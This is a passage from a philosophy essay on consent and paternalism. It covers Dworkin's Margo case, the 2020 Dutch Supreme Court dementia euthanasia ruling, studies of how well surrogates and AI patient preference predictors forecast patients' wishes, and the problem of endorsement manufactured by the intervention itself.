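Ronald Dworkin considers two versions of a case in which a Jehovah's Witness signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later asks for one. In the first version, he is competent when he needs blood, and he pleads for it. Ronald Dworkin thinks we should give it to him because his plea is a new exercise of autonomy. In the second version, the accident that made the transfusion necessary has also deranged him, and he demands blood. Ronald Dworkin thinks that giving it to him would violate his autonomy if he is going to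 recover his senses and be appalled.

Ronald Dworkin argues that the two versions differ because only the competent man has really changed his mind. The deranged Witness's future regret does not decide the second version, he says, since we would give blood to the competent man even if we knew that he would be appalled tomorrow. This is a good argument against letting predicted regret overrule a competent request. It applies less clearly to dementia, because someone with advanced dementia, unlike the deranged Witness, will not recover and have to live with what the doctors did.

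Ronald Dworkin's best-known case is Margo, from his 1993 book *Life's Dominion*. According to Bae (2018), in *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients*, the medical student Andrew Firlik met Margo when she had advanced dementia and found her severely incapacitated but one of the happiest people he had known. Ronald Dworkin asks us to imagine that years earlier she had signed a directive refusing everything except palliative care if she became demented. Suppose she now gets pneumonia, which antibiotics would easily cure.

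Ronald Dworkin would follow the directive. He distinguishes *experiential interests*, which are interests in having pleasant experiences, from *critical interests*, which are interests in living the kind of life one thinks good. Margo's pleasures count in favour of the antibiotics, but when she was competent she thought that a life ending in years of dementia would be worse, and Dworkin thinks her earlier view of her life as a whole should prevail.

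The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagrees. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argues that we should sometimes disregard directives that would hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. She also warns, as quoted in the University of Virginia School of Law's report *Dresser*, that people who write directives may not envision how they would experience life with dementia. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she adds that patients with dementia are people with disabilities, whose present interests others have a duty to protect.

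Ronald Dworkin can answer the point about ignorance by saying that Margo may have known she would be happy and still not have wanted her life to end that way, just as someone can refuse a drug that would make him contented and stupid. But this answer works only if her directive shows that she had thought about being happy. If she pictured herself miserable and frightened, doctors who let her die would be applying her decision to a situation she never considered.

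In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argues that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things, and not merely want them. Ronald Dworkin assumes that valuing requires a view of one's life as a whole, which they have lost. Jaworska denies that it does. A woman who no longer remembers her career may still care about helping the other residents in her care home, and feel ashamed when she lets one of them down. If so, she still has critical interests, and some of them may be new. Other people may need to help her act on them, but they shouldn't treat her only as someone to be kept comfortable.

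Jaworska's argument helps most in the earlier and middle stages of dementia. It would not protect a patient who has lost even the ability to value things but still enjoys her food and the sunshine. Dresser's argument would, because it depends on what the patient can enjoy. Together, the two objections make it hard to accept that a directive should always prevail, although neither shows that it should never prevail.

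### Preferences about which preference to follow

Ronald Dworkin appeals to a person's earlier decisions, while defenders of subsequent consent appeal to later ones. Davis (2004), in *Precedent autonomy and subsequent consent*, defends both appeals. He rejects the assumption that we can respect someone's autonomy only by following a preference she has now. He says we can respect a wish long before or after someone has it, just as we can celebrate an event long after it happened.

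When a person's earlier and later wishes conflict, he decides which to respect by looking for a further preference about how to resolve the conflict. A woman who is losing her competence may once have preferred that others follow her earlier wishes over her later ones. A child who is gaining competence will one day be able to prefer that his parents had followed his adult wishes over his childish ones. So respect for autonomy can mean following Margo's earlier wishes and the child's later ones.

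This explains why parents may rely on a child's later judgment and doctors on a patient's earlier one without being inconsistent. But it gives no answer when a person has two such preferences at different times, as the nobleman does. It also doesn't help if someone never thought about the conflict, unless we imagine what she would have preferred, which relies on hypothetical consent again.

*Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* defends the opposite view, that respecting a person's autonomy requires honouring only desires we can attribute to her now. On this view, a sleeping Jehovah's Witness still objects to blood, since people keep their beliefs when they sleep, but Margo no longer objects to antibiotics. This fits the common feeling that something has gone wrong if doctors withhold treatment from a cheerful woman because of a wish she no longer has. The deranged Witness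 is a harder case for this view, because he wants the blood now but will have his old convictions back next week.

### Whether the later patient is the same person

Some philosophers think that a person survives only if enough of her memories, beliefs and character continue. If so, severe dementia might end one person and leave another in her place. Margo would then have refused treatment for somebody else in her directive, and nobody has the authority to make that decision for a stranger. Parfit's work on later selves suggested this problem, and in a 1988 article Allen Buchanan examined how it affects advance directives.

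Ronald Dworkin believes that identity survives even the most serious dementia, and he admits that he would have to abandon many of his conclusions if he is wrong. *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* argues instead that the weaker a patient's connection to the person who signed a directive, the less authority the directive has. It also discusses Jeff McMahan, who supports Dworkin's conclusion for a different reason, respect for the earlier life as something nearly complete and with its own unity.

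If Margo were literally a new person, she would not own her savings and her children would be visiting a stranger, which few people would accept. Dougherty raises a similar objection to explaining the withdrawal of consent by dividing a person into separate selves. If Alfred's past self could not consent for his present self, it presumably could not make promises for him either, yet we expect people to keep promises they made years ago. The view that authority fades as connections weaken avoids these problems, but doctors must either give the antibiotics or withhold them, and nobody has said how weak the connections must become before doctors should give them.

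### The Dutch euthanasia case

A court case that began in the Netherlands in 2016 forced judges to decide some of these questions. A geriatrician in a nursing home in The Hague had ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia. She had written down her wishes in case she developed advanced dementia and had to enter a nursing home. The Tablet (2020) reports that the doctor put a sedative in her coffee before giving her the fatal drugs, and that she resisted the procedure. According to The Christian Post's *5 global developments in euthanasia, assisted suicide laws in 2020*, the doctor asked the family to help hold her down when her body started to resist.

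Prosecutors charged the doctor with murder. DutchNews.nl's *Supreme Court clears euthanasia doctor of murdering severe dementia patient* (2020) reports that they faulted her for not making sure that the patient still wanted to die. The family supported the doctor, according to Alzheimer Europe's *Scope of euthanasia expanded in Dutch law*. A district court found that she had acted with due care, but a medical disciplinary court gave her a warning.

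On 21 April 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the district court's decision and set aside the warning. *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia* (2020), the court's own account, explains that a doctor may follow a written request from someone who can no longer express her will because of advanced dementia. The request must specifically ask for euthanasia in that situation. The patient must be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement, and two independent doctors should normally advise beforehand. The disciplinary court had thought there was no room to interpret the woman's statement. The Supreme Court held instead that doctors may also consider other circumstances that show what a patient intended.

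The judges accepted that a patient's present behaviour can prevent euthanasia if it shows that her condition is not the one she described in her request. They treated the behaviour as evidence about whether the directive applies, not as a new decision that cancels it. This is close to Ronald Dworkin's view of the deranged Witness. But the Dutch Supreme Court (2020) also said, in its summary of the judgment, that a doctor may have reason to sedate a patient in advance because she might behave irrationally or unpredictably. A sedated patient can't give any more evidence, so a doctor has to be sure what her behaviour means before sedating her.

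The ruling differs from precedent autonomy because it requires unbearable suffering. A Dutch doctor could not end the life of a patient as happy as Margo, however clearly she had asked for it when competent. The patient must have written a directive and must also be suffering unbearably now, which is the kind of limit Dresser wants. The cases also differ because Margo asked doctors to leave her alone, whereas the Dutch patient asked them to act on the body of someone who might struggle.

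The ruling left doctors a lot of discretion. Cardinal Willem Eijk, a trained physician who speaks for the Dutch bishops on ethics, complained that this would make doctors less certain about what they may do. Buijsen argues in *Mutatis mutandis on euthanasia and advanced dementia in the Netherlands* that both judgments are fundamentally flawed. The committees that review every Dutch euthanasia case nevertheless relaxed their guidance that November, according to DutchNews.nl's *More room for doctors to grant euthanasia to deeply demented patients* (2020).

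### Overriding a competent refusal

Drunkenness, derangement and dementia give an intervener some reason to discount what a person says now. Overriding someone who is sober, informed and able to decide is much harder to justify.

Hypothetical consent can't settle which judgment counts if the idealising conditions are modest, such as being sober and informed. Ruth already meets those conditions, as did Fatima, who was sober and had heard the warnings. Daniel can get a different answer from an idealised Ruth only by changing her values, and then he is no longer consulting her.

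Subsequent consent also fails as a test. Sun imagines a surgeon repairing a patient's broken nose. The patient has refused any cosmetic work, but the surgeon does some anyway, predicting that the patient will like it. The patient wakes up and loves his new nose. Sun thinks the surgeon has still seriously wronged him, and that this would also be true if the patient were angry at first and only stopped minding years later.

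That leaves only self-binding prior consent. The strongest case for it comes from the philosopher Andy Egan, whose example Dougherty discusses. Egan imagines "Subtle Sirens", whose song leaves people calm and rational but changes what they want. Odysseus has told his crew to keep him tied up. After hearing the song, he explains that he would now rather stay and listen than go home to his wife and son. An audience at a philosophy conference voted 27 to 10 that the crew may keep him tied up. If the crew must release him, people have no way to protect what they care about most from a change of heart they dread. Dougherty grants that being ruled by one's past self is as much self-rule as being ruled by one's present self.

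But he sides with the minority and thinks that the crew are effectively kidnapping Odysseus. The vote doesn't settle the question, and some of the 27 may have been influenced by the Sirens' role in causing Odysseus's change of mind. Perhaps fewer would have kept him tied up if he had changed his mind after thinking quietly about his marriage.

Dougherty's argument against self-binding compares two rules for a society, one that always lets people withdraw consent and one that makes consent binding, like a promise. The second rule would help people who lose their nerve before an operation they need, but it would also trap people who spoke carelessly. In one of his examples, a man in love gives his boyfriend permission to enter his home at any time, and they later become bitter enemies. Dougherty thinks that being free to withdraw consent probably matters more than being able to bind oneself,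 but he is more confident that the first rule leads to fewer mistakes. Anyone can ask a person what she wants now, whereas memories of what she said before are unreliable, and a rapist could claim to have believed that she once gave unconditional consent.

A careful written directive removes much of the doubt about what someone said, and Dougherty accepts that some contracts bind people for this reason. Sun's objection still applies to such a directive. She discusses a real video of a woman about to swing into a canyon on a rope. Earlier that day, the woman had told her boyfriend to push her if she couldn't jump. At the edge she begs him not to, but he pushes her, and she later said she was glad. Sun argues that he still wronged her, because consent protects people's bodily integrity as well as their considered plans, and bodily integrity includes how they experience their own bodies at the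 time. Sun holds that even a terrified person's refusal withdraws consent. Others may sometimes be right to override that refusal, as when a family commits a suicidal relative to hospital, but they then act without the person's consent and have reason to feel guilty.

Where someone's body is at stake, Dougherty and Sun seem to have the better case, because a mistake is so hard to reverse and the person has to undergo it while objecting. But Sun limits her argument to bodies and allows that people can give up property irrevocably, as when they make a gift. So if Ruth handed Daniel her keys at six and told him not to return them before morning, he might be entitled to keep them until then even if she is sober at midnight, but he would need a much better reason to pry them out of her hand.

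The table covers every combination of test results, assuming as before that nobody else is in danger and that Daniel is keeping keys he already holds. Hypothetical consent depends on what Ruth would tell him to do if she were sober and knew the state of the road. Passing more tests does not always strengthen Daniel's case, because much depends on whether Ruth can decide for herself at midnight.

| What happens | Prior | Hypothetical | Subsequent | May Daniel keep the keys? |
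|---|---|---|---|---|
| She told him to keep them if she got drunk. She is drunk, and accepts it at breakfast. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but at breakfast she is too humiliated to accept it. | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The subject never came up. She is drunk, and accepts it at breakfast. | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, while she is drunk |
| The subject never came up. She is drunk and the bridge is out. She leaves angry and never learns about the bridge. | No | Yes | No | Yes, until she is sober enough to understand about the bridge |
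| She told him to keep them if she drank at all. She has one glass and can drive safely, but lets the matter go at breakfast. | Yes | No | Yes | Only if she could bind herself at six |
| The same, but she is still angry at breakfast. | Yes | No | No | Only if she could bind herself at six |
| She told him never to keep them. She is sober and knows the road, but doesn't hold it against him at breakfast. | No | No | Yes | No, though she has given up her complaint |
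| The same, but she is still angry at breakfast. | No | No | No | No |

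## Evidence on predicted consent and on later views of treatment

The table lists what Ruth would say if sober and what she will say at breakfast as known facts, but at midnight Daniel has to guess both. Doctors who treat patients without their agreement have to make similar guesses, and researchers have studied for decades how often such guesses are right.

### How well families predict

When a patient cannot decide about her treatment, doctors in most American states turn to a *surrogate*, usually a close relative, to decide for her. The surrogate is instructed to use *substituted judgment*, which means making the decision the patient would have made if she were capable. This is a form of hypothetical consent that idealises the patient only slightly, by imagining her able to decide, and it depends on how well the surrogate can predict her decision.

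Researchers test surrogates' predictions with imaginary cases, because nobody can check a prediction against what an unconscious patient wants. For example, they ask a patient whether she would want doctors to restart her heart if it stopped after months in a coma, and they separately ask her surrogate to guess her answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 such studies, with 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Across 19,526 comparisons of guesses with patients' answers, surrogates were correct about 68% of the time.

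Surrogates whom patients had chosen seemed no more accurate than next of kin, and surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes with her seemed no more accurate than those who had not. Results on discussion vary between studies. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study in which surrogates who had talked with the patient beforehand predicted markedly better. Across the dementia studies in that review, agreement ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%.

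A general rule that ignores a patient's own views can predict her treatment preferences about as accurately as surrogates do. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007) tested a rule drawn from American opinion surveys. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if it has at least a 1% chance of leaving her able to reason, remember and communicate, and that she doesn't want it otherwise. In the scenarios the rule could handle, which were probably easier than average, it was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time.

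Predictions can also be accurate overall and still fail for the patients for whom prediction matters most. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, researchers asked 200 patients whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and asked their surrogates to predict the patients' answers.

| | Patient would want the drug | Patient would refuse it |
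|---|---|---|
| Surrogate predicted yes | 191 | 4 |
| Surrogate predicted no | 4 | 1 |

The surrogates were right in 192 of 200 cases, or 96%. Only five patients would have refused the drug, so predicting "yes" for everybody would have been right in 195 cases. The surrogates identified one of the five who would have refused.

Statisticians allow for this with a measure called *kappa*:

*κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)*,

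where *pₒ* is the agreement they observe and *pₑ* is the agreement they would expect if surrogates said "yes" just as often but at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Here *pₒ* is 0.96 and *pₑ* is about 0.951, so kappa is only about 0.18. Over all four stroke scenarios, surrogates agreed with patients 76.5% of the time, but kappa was never higher than 0.18 and in one scenario it was slightly below zero.

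According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, surrogates are no more reliable than chance. The 68% figure contradicts this if "chance" means tossing a coin, but the stroke figures come close to supporting it if "chance" means guessing without any knowledge of the particular patient.

This is a problem for using hypothetical consent in practice, because hypothetical consent matters most for patients with unusual wishes, such as Enoch's Christian Scientist. A surrogate who assumes that everybody wants to be saved will be wrong about her, even though the assumption is correct for nearly all patients.

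### Computer programs that predict preferences

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor*. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about their age, religion, education, attitudes and experience of illness, and about what they would want in various medical situations. A statistical model would then estimate what an incapacitated patient would choose, based on the answers of people with similar characteristics.

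The main objection, which *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* repeats, is that a decision about a patient should reflect her own values, not correlations with her race or age. VanDeVeer would presumably have agreed, since his test depends on what this particular person would consent to. The objection is convincing if a hospital treats the prediction as the patient's consent, but less so if it uses the prediction as evidence, because relatives also fall back on what people of her age and religion usually want.

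Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, tried to answer the objection with data about the individual. They proposed further training a large language model (a program that has learned to produce text from large amounts of writing) on material by or about the patient, such as emails, health records and interviews.

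Two years later, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) had not yet finished a prototype, but they answered their critics at length in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. In one of their examples, the program points to an old email in which a man wrote that he would never want to be kept alive, as a friend's father had been, if he could not communicate. The email is much better evidence of his wishes than his age is, and his family can read it and decide whether he meant it.

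Starke and colleagues, who were among the sceptics, built the first working predictor. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey answers from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used demographic data, another used the kind of data found in health records, and a third added richer information about individual preferences. All three predicted better than the participants' partners, with accuracy of up to 70.6%.

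Predicting more accurately than the partners is an achievement, but a program with this accuracy still gets about three people in ten wrong on a matter of life and death. To know how much it has learned about individuals, we would also have to compare it with predicting the more popular answer for everyone. If 65% of people want resuscitation, always predicting "yes" is already 65% accurate.

Outside medicine, personalised language models have predicted people's survey answers less accurately than the average answer did. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) re-examines models that Toubia and colleagues built from people's survey records to predict their answers to further questions. Because people don't always answer a survey the same way twice, the researchers measured the models against how accurately people reproduced their own earlier answers. The personalised model reached 89.0% of that accuracy,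 while predicting the average answer for everyone, without using any personal data, reached 92.6%.

Earp and colleagues cite a more hopeful result, in which a model based on interviews predicted people's preferences and attitudes with about 85% accuracy. But this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate it would have been to predict the average answer for everyone. Starke and his colleague Ralf Jox had warned that a personalised model might fall back on the most common views in its original training data, even if the patient held the opposite view. Earp and colleagues reply that this is a technical problem and that only experiments can show how serious it is. They are right that experiments are needed, but the survey results suggest that the warning deserves attention.

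Medical records often leave out what marginalised patients want, according to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025). Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have an order against resuscitation, partly because of mistrust of doctors. A program trained on these orders to predict patients' wishes might instead predict who trusts hospitals, not who wants to live on a ventilator. *Patient preference predictors revisited* criticises predictors for ignoring the setting, the timing and the patient's relationships. A woman might accept a ventilator for a week while her son flies home, but refuse it for a year.

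Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style have suggested a use that avoids many of these problems. The program could draft an advance directive while the patient is still well, and she could correct it before approving it. Its mistakes would then matter much less, and the doctors would have her prior consent instead of a guess.

### How long advance wishes last

A doctor who follows a directive has to assume that the patient hasn't changed her mind since writing it, though he doesn't have to predict what she would have written.

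Reviews disagree about how safe this assumption is. An older review by Auriemma and colleagues, as summarised in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, found that most patients' end-of-life wishes were stable, though about 30% of patients changed theirs. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from 25 later studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of them, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once.

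A later review suggests that earlier ones found patients' views more stable because they relied on studies that asked patients only twice, a short time apart. Among the 15 best studies in the later review, each additional round of questions was associated with about seven percentage points more patients changing their minds.

Asking patients more often detects more real changes of mind, but it also records more mistakes as changes. Suppose that a patient's wishes never change but she ticks the wrong box one time in ten. The chance that she will seem to have changed her mind is 18% if researchers ask her twice and 41% if they ask her five times. Some of the instability that Murali and colleagues report could therefore be due to their method of counting, which classes a patient as unstable after a single different answer, even if she later returns to her first one. This method also means that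 we can't compare their figures with the 68% for surrogates, which counts every answer separately.

Stability also depends on what the question is about. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks after an acute illness. Only 61% gave a stable answer about how important it was to extend their lives, but at least 80% did so about each of five other aims, such as staying independent and being comfortable. A directive to keep someone comfortable will probably stay accurate for longer than one about how hard to try to extend their life, though doctors often need the second kind.

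Murali and colleagues found that changes in patients' treatment preferences were associated with hopelessness, depression, distress, recent time in hospital and misunderstanding of the prognosis. These factors call for different responses. If a patient wanted aggressive treatment because she thought her cancer was curable, her wishes after learning the truth should replace the earlier ones. If she decides against treatment during a week of despair, her doctors have some reason to wait and ask again.

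The review recommends preparing patients and families to decide when the time comes, instead of relying on documents. This is good advice for patients who can still decide, but once a patient has lost capacity, the alternative to her old directive is usually a relative's prediction, and relatives don't predict well. Patients can make a directive more reliable by renewing it regularly, as Jessica did when she revised hers after her relapse.

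### What patients say after compulsory treatment

Stone's "thank you" theory predicts that patients who object to hospital treatment will be grateful once they recover. Gardner and colleagues (1999) tested this in *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*. They interviewed 433 patients (293 voluntary and 140 involuntary) within two days of admission to two psychiatric hospitals in Pennsylvania and Virginia. They interviewed 270 of them again about a month after discharge.

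At the first interview, 64 of the patients who gave usable answers both times said that they did not need to be in hospital. At the second, 33 of them (52%) said that they had needed it. Only 9 of the 198 who first said they needed to be there later said they had not. If patients had just been wavering, about as many should have moved in each direction, so this is good evidence that experience or recovery changed their opinion.

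The 52% includes people who had agreed to go into hospital while doubting they needed it. Among involuntarily admitted patients who had denied needing admission, 61% still denied it afterwards. Patients who had felt coerced were also less likely to change their minds (44%) than those who had not (72%).

Even patients who came to agree that they had needed treatment did not seem grateful for being forced to accept it. Patients reported about as much coercion at the second interview as at the first. Their views of how fairly staff had treated them had not improved, nor had their feelings about the admission. Gardner and colleagues compare this with other ordeals inflicted by someone unjust or insensitive. A person may believe that such an ordeal made her stronger and still feel no gratitude to whoever put her through it.

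Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues recruited 2,326 involuntary patients in 11 European countries between 2003 and 2005 for *Patients' views of involuntary hospital admission after 1 and 3 months* (2010). They asked patients whether they now thought their admission was right or wrong, on a scale from 0 ("entirely wrong") to 10 ("entirely right"), and counted any answer above 5 as favourable. Of the patients they reached, 55% gave a favourable answer after one month and 63% after three months. Opinion was quite polarised, with 24% giving a 10 at three months and 13% a 0.

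At three months, the share of patients with a favourable view ranged from 46% to 86% between countries, and differences in the patients' diagnoses, symptoms and circumstances did not explain this. Priebe and colleagues found some sign that patients were more positive where the law protected them better, but they call this speculative. Hospitals in different countries may also treat patients differently. If so, nobody can predict a patient's later view from her illness alone, because it also depends on how the hospital will treat her.

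English patients were among the least favourable about their admission. At 20 English hospitals outside the main study, 45% thought after a month that their admission had been right, and 50% thought so after three months. In the national cohort to which these hospitals belonged, 40% thought so a year after admission. Different patients answered at different times, so the drop does not prove that individuals changed their minds again, but it suggests that approval does not simply grow as people recover.

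Patients may think they needed treatment without being grateful for it, and may still feel coerced. *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal* reports on patients at two South African hospitals. At discharge, two thirds recognised that they had needed hospital, but only a little over a third were pleased that they had gone, and 73% had felt coerced. The study could therefore be cited for or against involuntary treatment, depending on which figure is quoted.

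None of these questions quite measures subsequent consent, which requires a patient to give up her complaint. Katsakou and colleagues also found mixed views among some of the involuntary patients they interviewed. These patients thought they had needed urgent treatment and that hospital had prevented further harm, but that help at home or a shorter voluntary stay might have been enough. If asked only whether the admission was right, such a patient would have to answer yes or no.

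How staff treat patients may also affect what they later accept. In *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, which covers ten European countries, 57.7% of patients who had received forced medication approved, after three months, of their admission, compared with 64.6% of those who had not. Staff may have used force on patients who were already more opposed to treatment, so the force might not explain the difference.

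### The people who don't answer

In the English cohort, 1,570 patients were eligible. Researchers interviewed about half of them soon after admission and only 396 a year later. The 40% who approved were therefore about 158 people. If everyone who gave no answer disapproved, the true approval rate would be 10%, and if they all approved, it would be 85%. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is so wide that we can infer little from the 40% about involuntary patients as a whole.

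Patients who are angry with a hospital may refuse to speak to a researcher on its wards, which would make approval look too high. But people who have recovered and moved away are also hard to find, and missing them could make approval look too low. Gardner and colleagues compared the patients they reached with those they lost and found no difference in how coerced the patients had felt at admission or in whether they had thought they needed hospital. This suggests that the two groups started with similar views, but not that their later views were the same.

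The results leave out patients who die before the second interview. If a patient kills herself a month after a traumatic admission, she isn't counted among those who disapproved of it.

In the ten-country study, 11.2% of the patients interviewed at three months were still in hospital, where those hoping to go home had an obvious reason to agree with the staff. Gardner and colleagues avoided this problem by interviewing people who were back in the community and under no legal compulsion to accept treatment, and by promising them confidentiality. They also checked whether a better mood or fear of being sent back had made people more positive in general. Such a change should also have softened patients' views about coercion and fairness, but those views had not softened.

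In an earlier American study, Kane and colleagues interviewed 75 involuntary patients and then, before discharge, reinterviewed the 35 who had objected most strongly. These patients had become more favourable. But extreme answers tend to become more moderate when researchers repeat a question, even if nothing has happened in between, so selecting the strongest objectors could explain some of the change.

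The hardest problem is the lack of a comparison group. To learn whether admission made these patients more satisfied than leaving them alone would have, researchers would need to follow similar people who were not admitted. Ideally they would assign people to admission at random, but Priebe and colleagues note that ethical and practical reasons may rule out random assignment.

A high approval rate is difficult to interpret without a comparison. Suppose that 63 out of 100 people whom a hospital admits later say that this was right, and that 70 out of 100 similar people whom it leaves alone later say the same about being left alone. Most people in both groups would approve of what the hospital did, so it could not use approval to choose between the two policies. The comparison could also overstate approval of leaving people alone, because those who died afterwards could not complain. The treatment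 itself might even cause later approval, as experiments that induce approval suggest.

### How accurate a prediction would have to be

Suppose a confused patient is refusing treatment, and her doctors think there is a probability *p* that she would consent if her mind were clear. Let *H* be how bad it would be, by her own standards, to leave her untreated if she would have consented. Let *W* be how bad it would be to force treatment on her if she would not have. On a simple expected-cost calculation, the doctors should override her refusal only if *pH* is greater than *(1 − p)W*, which means

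*p > W / (W + H)*.

If the two mistakes are equally bad, *p* has to be more than 50%. If wrongly forcing treatment on her is four times as bad as wrongly leaving her untreated, *p* has to be more than 80%, and if it is nine times as bad, more than 90%. The same calculation works for subsequent consent if *p* is the chance that she will accept the treatment later.

The rates found among involuntary patients are far below the higher figures. Of the committed patients in Gardner's study who denied needing hospital, only 39% changed their minds, so a doctor who expected all of them to do so would have been wrong about most of them. The 63% in the European study would be enough only if wrongly forcing someone were less than about 1.7 times as bad as wrongly leaving her alone. Even that assumes we count an answer of "right" as consent and ignore everyone who did not answer.

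Doctors might do better if they could predict which patients will later approve, but the studies offer little help. Neither Gardner and colleagues nor Priebe and colleagues found that the severity of symptoms at admission predicted later views. Patients who lived alone were less likely to approve in the European study but more likely to in the English cohort.

A prediction used to override a refusal also has to be accurate for people who are refusing, not just for patients in general. The surrogates in the stroke study were right 96% of the time, but they wrongly predicted consent for four of the five patients who would have refused.

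A paternalist could use the formula to justify intervening even when consent is very unlikely. If Daniel thinks a fatal crash would be 99 times as bad as wrongly keeping Ruth's keys for the night, he needs only a 1% chance that she would consent. He would then be acting almost entirely on the size of the danger. This may be acceptable while she is drunk, but Rob could use the same arithmetic against Fatima, who is sober and knows the risk to her hearing. The formula therefore applies only once the intervener has shown that the person cannot properly decide for herself. If she can, even a perfect prediction is not enough, which is why Sun's surgeon wronged his patient despite correctly predicting that he would love his new nose.

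Someone has to decide for an unconscious patient who has refused nothing, and every option relies on a guess. A predictor that is right 70% of the time may therefore be worth using if the alternative is right 68% of the time. Earp and colleagues originally argued that their program would need to be only somewhat more accurate than surrogates, but they now concede it is unclear how much accuracy would justify building it. Nikola Biller-Andorno and colleagues reply that it should be clearly more accurate before doctors use it to challenge a family's judgment. A patient who is refusing treatment needs stronger protection than either standard gives her, because doctors can also leave her alone.

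The less an intervener does, the less accurate his prediction of consent needs to be. If Daniel keeps Ruth's car keys only until morning and has guessed wrong, she has to pay for a taxi and loses some dignity, but she can correct him the next day. A hospital that detains someone for months on an equally uncertain prediction risks doing her far more harm before it discovers its mistake.

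## Endorsement produced by the intervention itself

Suppose a hospital detains a woman against her will, and the staff wear her down until she believes whatever they tell her. When she leaves, she sincerely says they were right to detain her. But she would have said the same if the hospital had done her nothing but harm.

A person judges a past intervention using the values, beliefs and memories she has at the time of judging. If the intervention changed them, her approval may show only that the change worked. *Manufactured endorsement* is later endorsement that exists because the intervention changed how the person judges, not because she assessed it well. Daniel could manufacture Ruth's approval by giving her a false account of what she did at midnight, by falsely telling her that a tree had fallen across her track, or by convincing her over the years that he should make her decisions.

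People treat a person's later approval either as evidence that the intervention was good for her or as her way of giving up a complaint about it. Manufactured approval fails in both roles. It is worthless as evidence if she would have approved whatever happened. It also can't give up her complaint, because that takes informed and voluntary consent, even if the intervention did help her. If Daniel was right to keep Ruth's keys but lied to her about the tree, she has not validly given up her complaint against him.

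### Carter's condition

Carter's theory is especially vulnerable to this problem because it lets later consent justify coercion. Her own example of an improper way to get that consent was brainwashing. She therefore added a condition that, in Phipps-Morgan's paraphrase, the interference itself must not cause the later consent. The intervener may not secure it by brainwashing the person, distorting her desires, beliefs or preferences, or withholding relevant information. Carter had already made a similar exception in her 1974 thesis for consent that someone gains by "warping" the other person's preferences.

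Read literally, the condition would rule out almost all later consent. The man on Mill's bridge accepts the rescue because his rescuer has pulled him back and shown him the rotten planks, so the interference is part of the cause of his consent. Carter presumably meant to exclude only some ways of causing it. "Warping" and "distorting" describe those ways but don't help us recognise them, because we can call a preference warped only if we have some idea of what it should be. A cult leader and his followers' families may disagree about whether he is correcting his followers' preferences or distorting them.

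The ban on withholding information is easier to apply. Suppose Ruth accepts what Daniel did because she doesn't know that a sober guest had offered to drive her home in her own car. Someone can find out whether this matters by telling her, without having to decide what her preferences ought to be.

### Chwang's two answers

Chwang imagines a mad scientist who stops people in the street, does various things to them and then brainwashes them into consenting. He suggests treating this as an ordinary case of vacillation, in which a person has held two opinions and we must decide which counts. He says the opinion she had before the brainwashing surely counts for more, so brainwashing may pose no special problem for subsequent consent.

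This gives the right result for the scientist's victims, but not because their objection came first. A man might join a cult at twenty and be thoroughly indoctrinated. When he is thirty, his sister takes him away against his will, and after a year of living freely he thanks her. In his case, brainwashing produced the earlier opinion. The result should depend on which opinion came from brainwashing, and we can't determine that from the order in which he held them.

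Chwang sees that his answer fails for children. The child of cult members grows into her opinions without ever having had a chance to object to her upbringing, so there is no earlier opinion to consult. He credits Haley Richmond, who wrote about consent in education, with pointing out that this problem is not limited to religious zealots. Nearly all successful parents restrict their children and also teach them the values by which the children later approve of the restrictions. If approval did not count whenever parents had taught the standard behind it, no parent could win Gerald Dworkin's wager.

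Chwang's other answer is that only some causal routes to consent are legitimate. Brainwashing is illegitimate because it bypasses the person's rational processes, whereas the man held back from the bridge still has to make up his own mind. He thinks we need this distinction anyway, because consent given before an operation is also void if it was produced by brainwashing. He leaves defenders of consent to work out exactly where the line falls.

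Joel Feinberg's account of how children become autonomous helps a little in drawing this line. As Phipps-Morgan explains, Feinberg thought that a newborn contributes very little to her own character, though her genes and early surroundings incline it to develop in a particular direction. Parents who care about the adult she will become should respect that inclination as it emerges. She contributes more as she grows, until she is largely in charge of herself. Everyone's character is subject to outside influence, so Feinberg does not require anyone's to be free of it.

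Two hypothetical fathers made their daughters practise the violin, and both daughters thanked them at thirty. The first father answered his daughter's complaints, let her spend time with children who didn't play, and would have let her stop at fourteen if she still hated it. The second punished his daughter for every doubt and kept her away from anyone who might encourage it. The second daughter's thanks count for less because she had so little part in forming the standards behind them. We know this from how the fathers behaved, since both daughters said the same thing, so the daughters' approval provides less of the justification than Dworkin's wager suggests.

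### Four ways to check an approval

A defender of subsequent consent could try to screen out manufactured endorsement in at least four ways, each of which works only in some cases.

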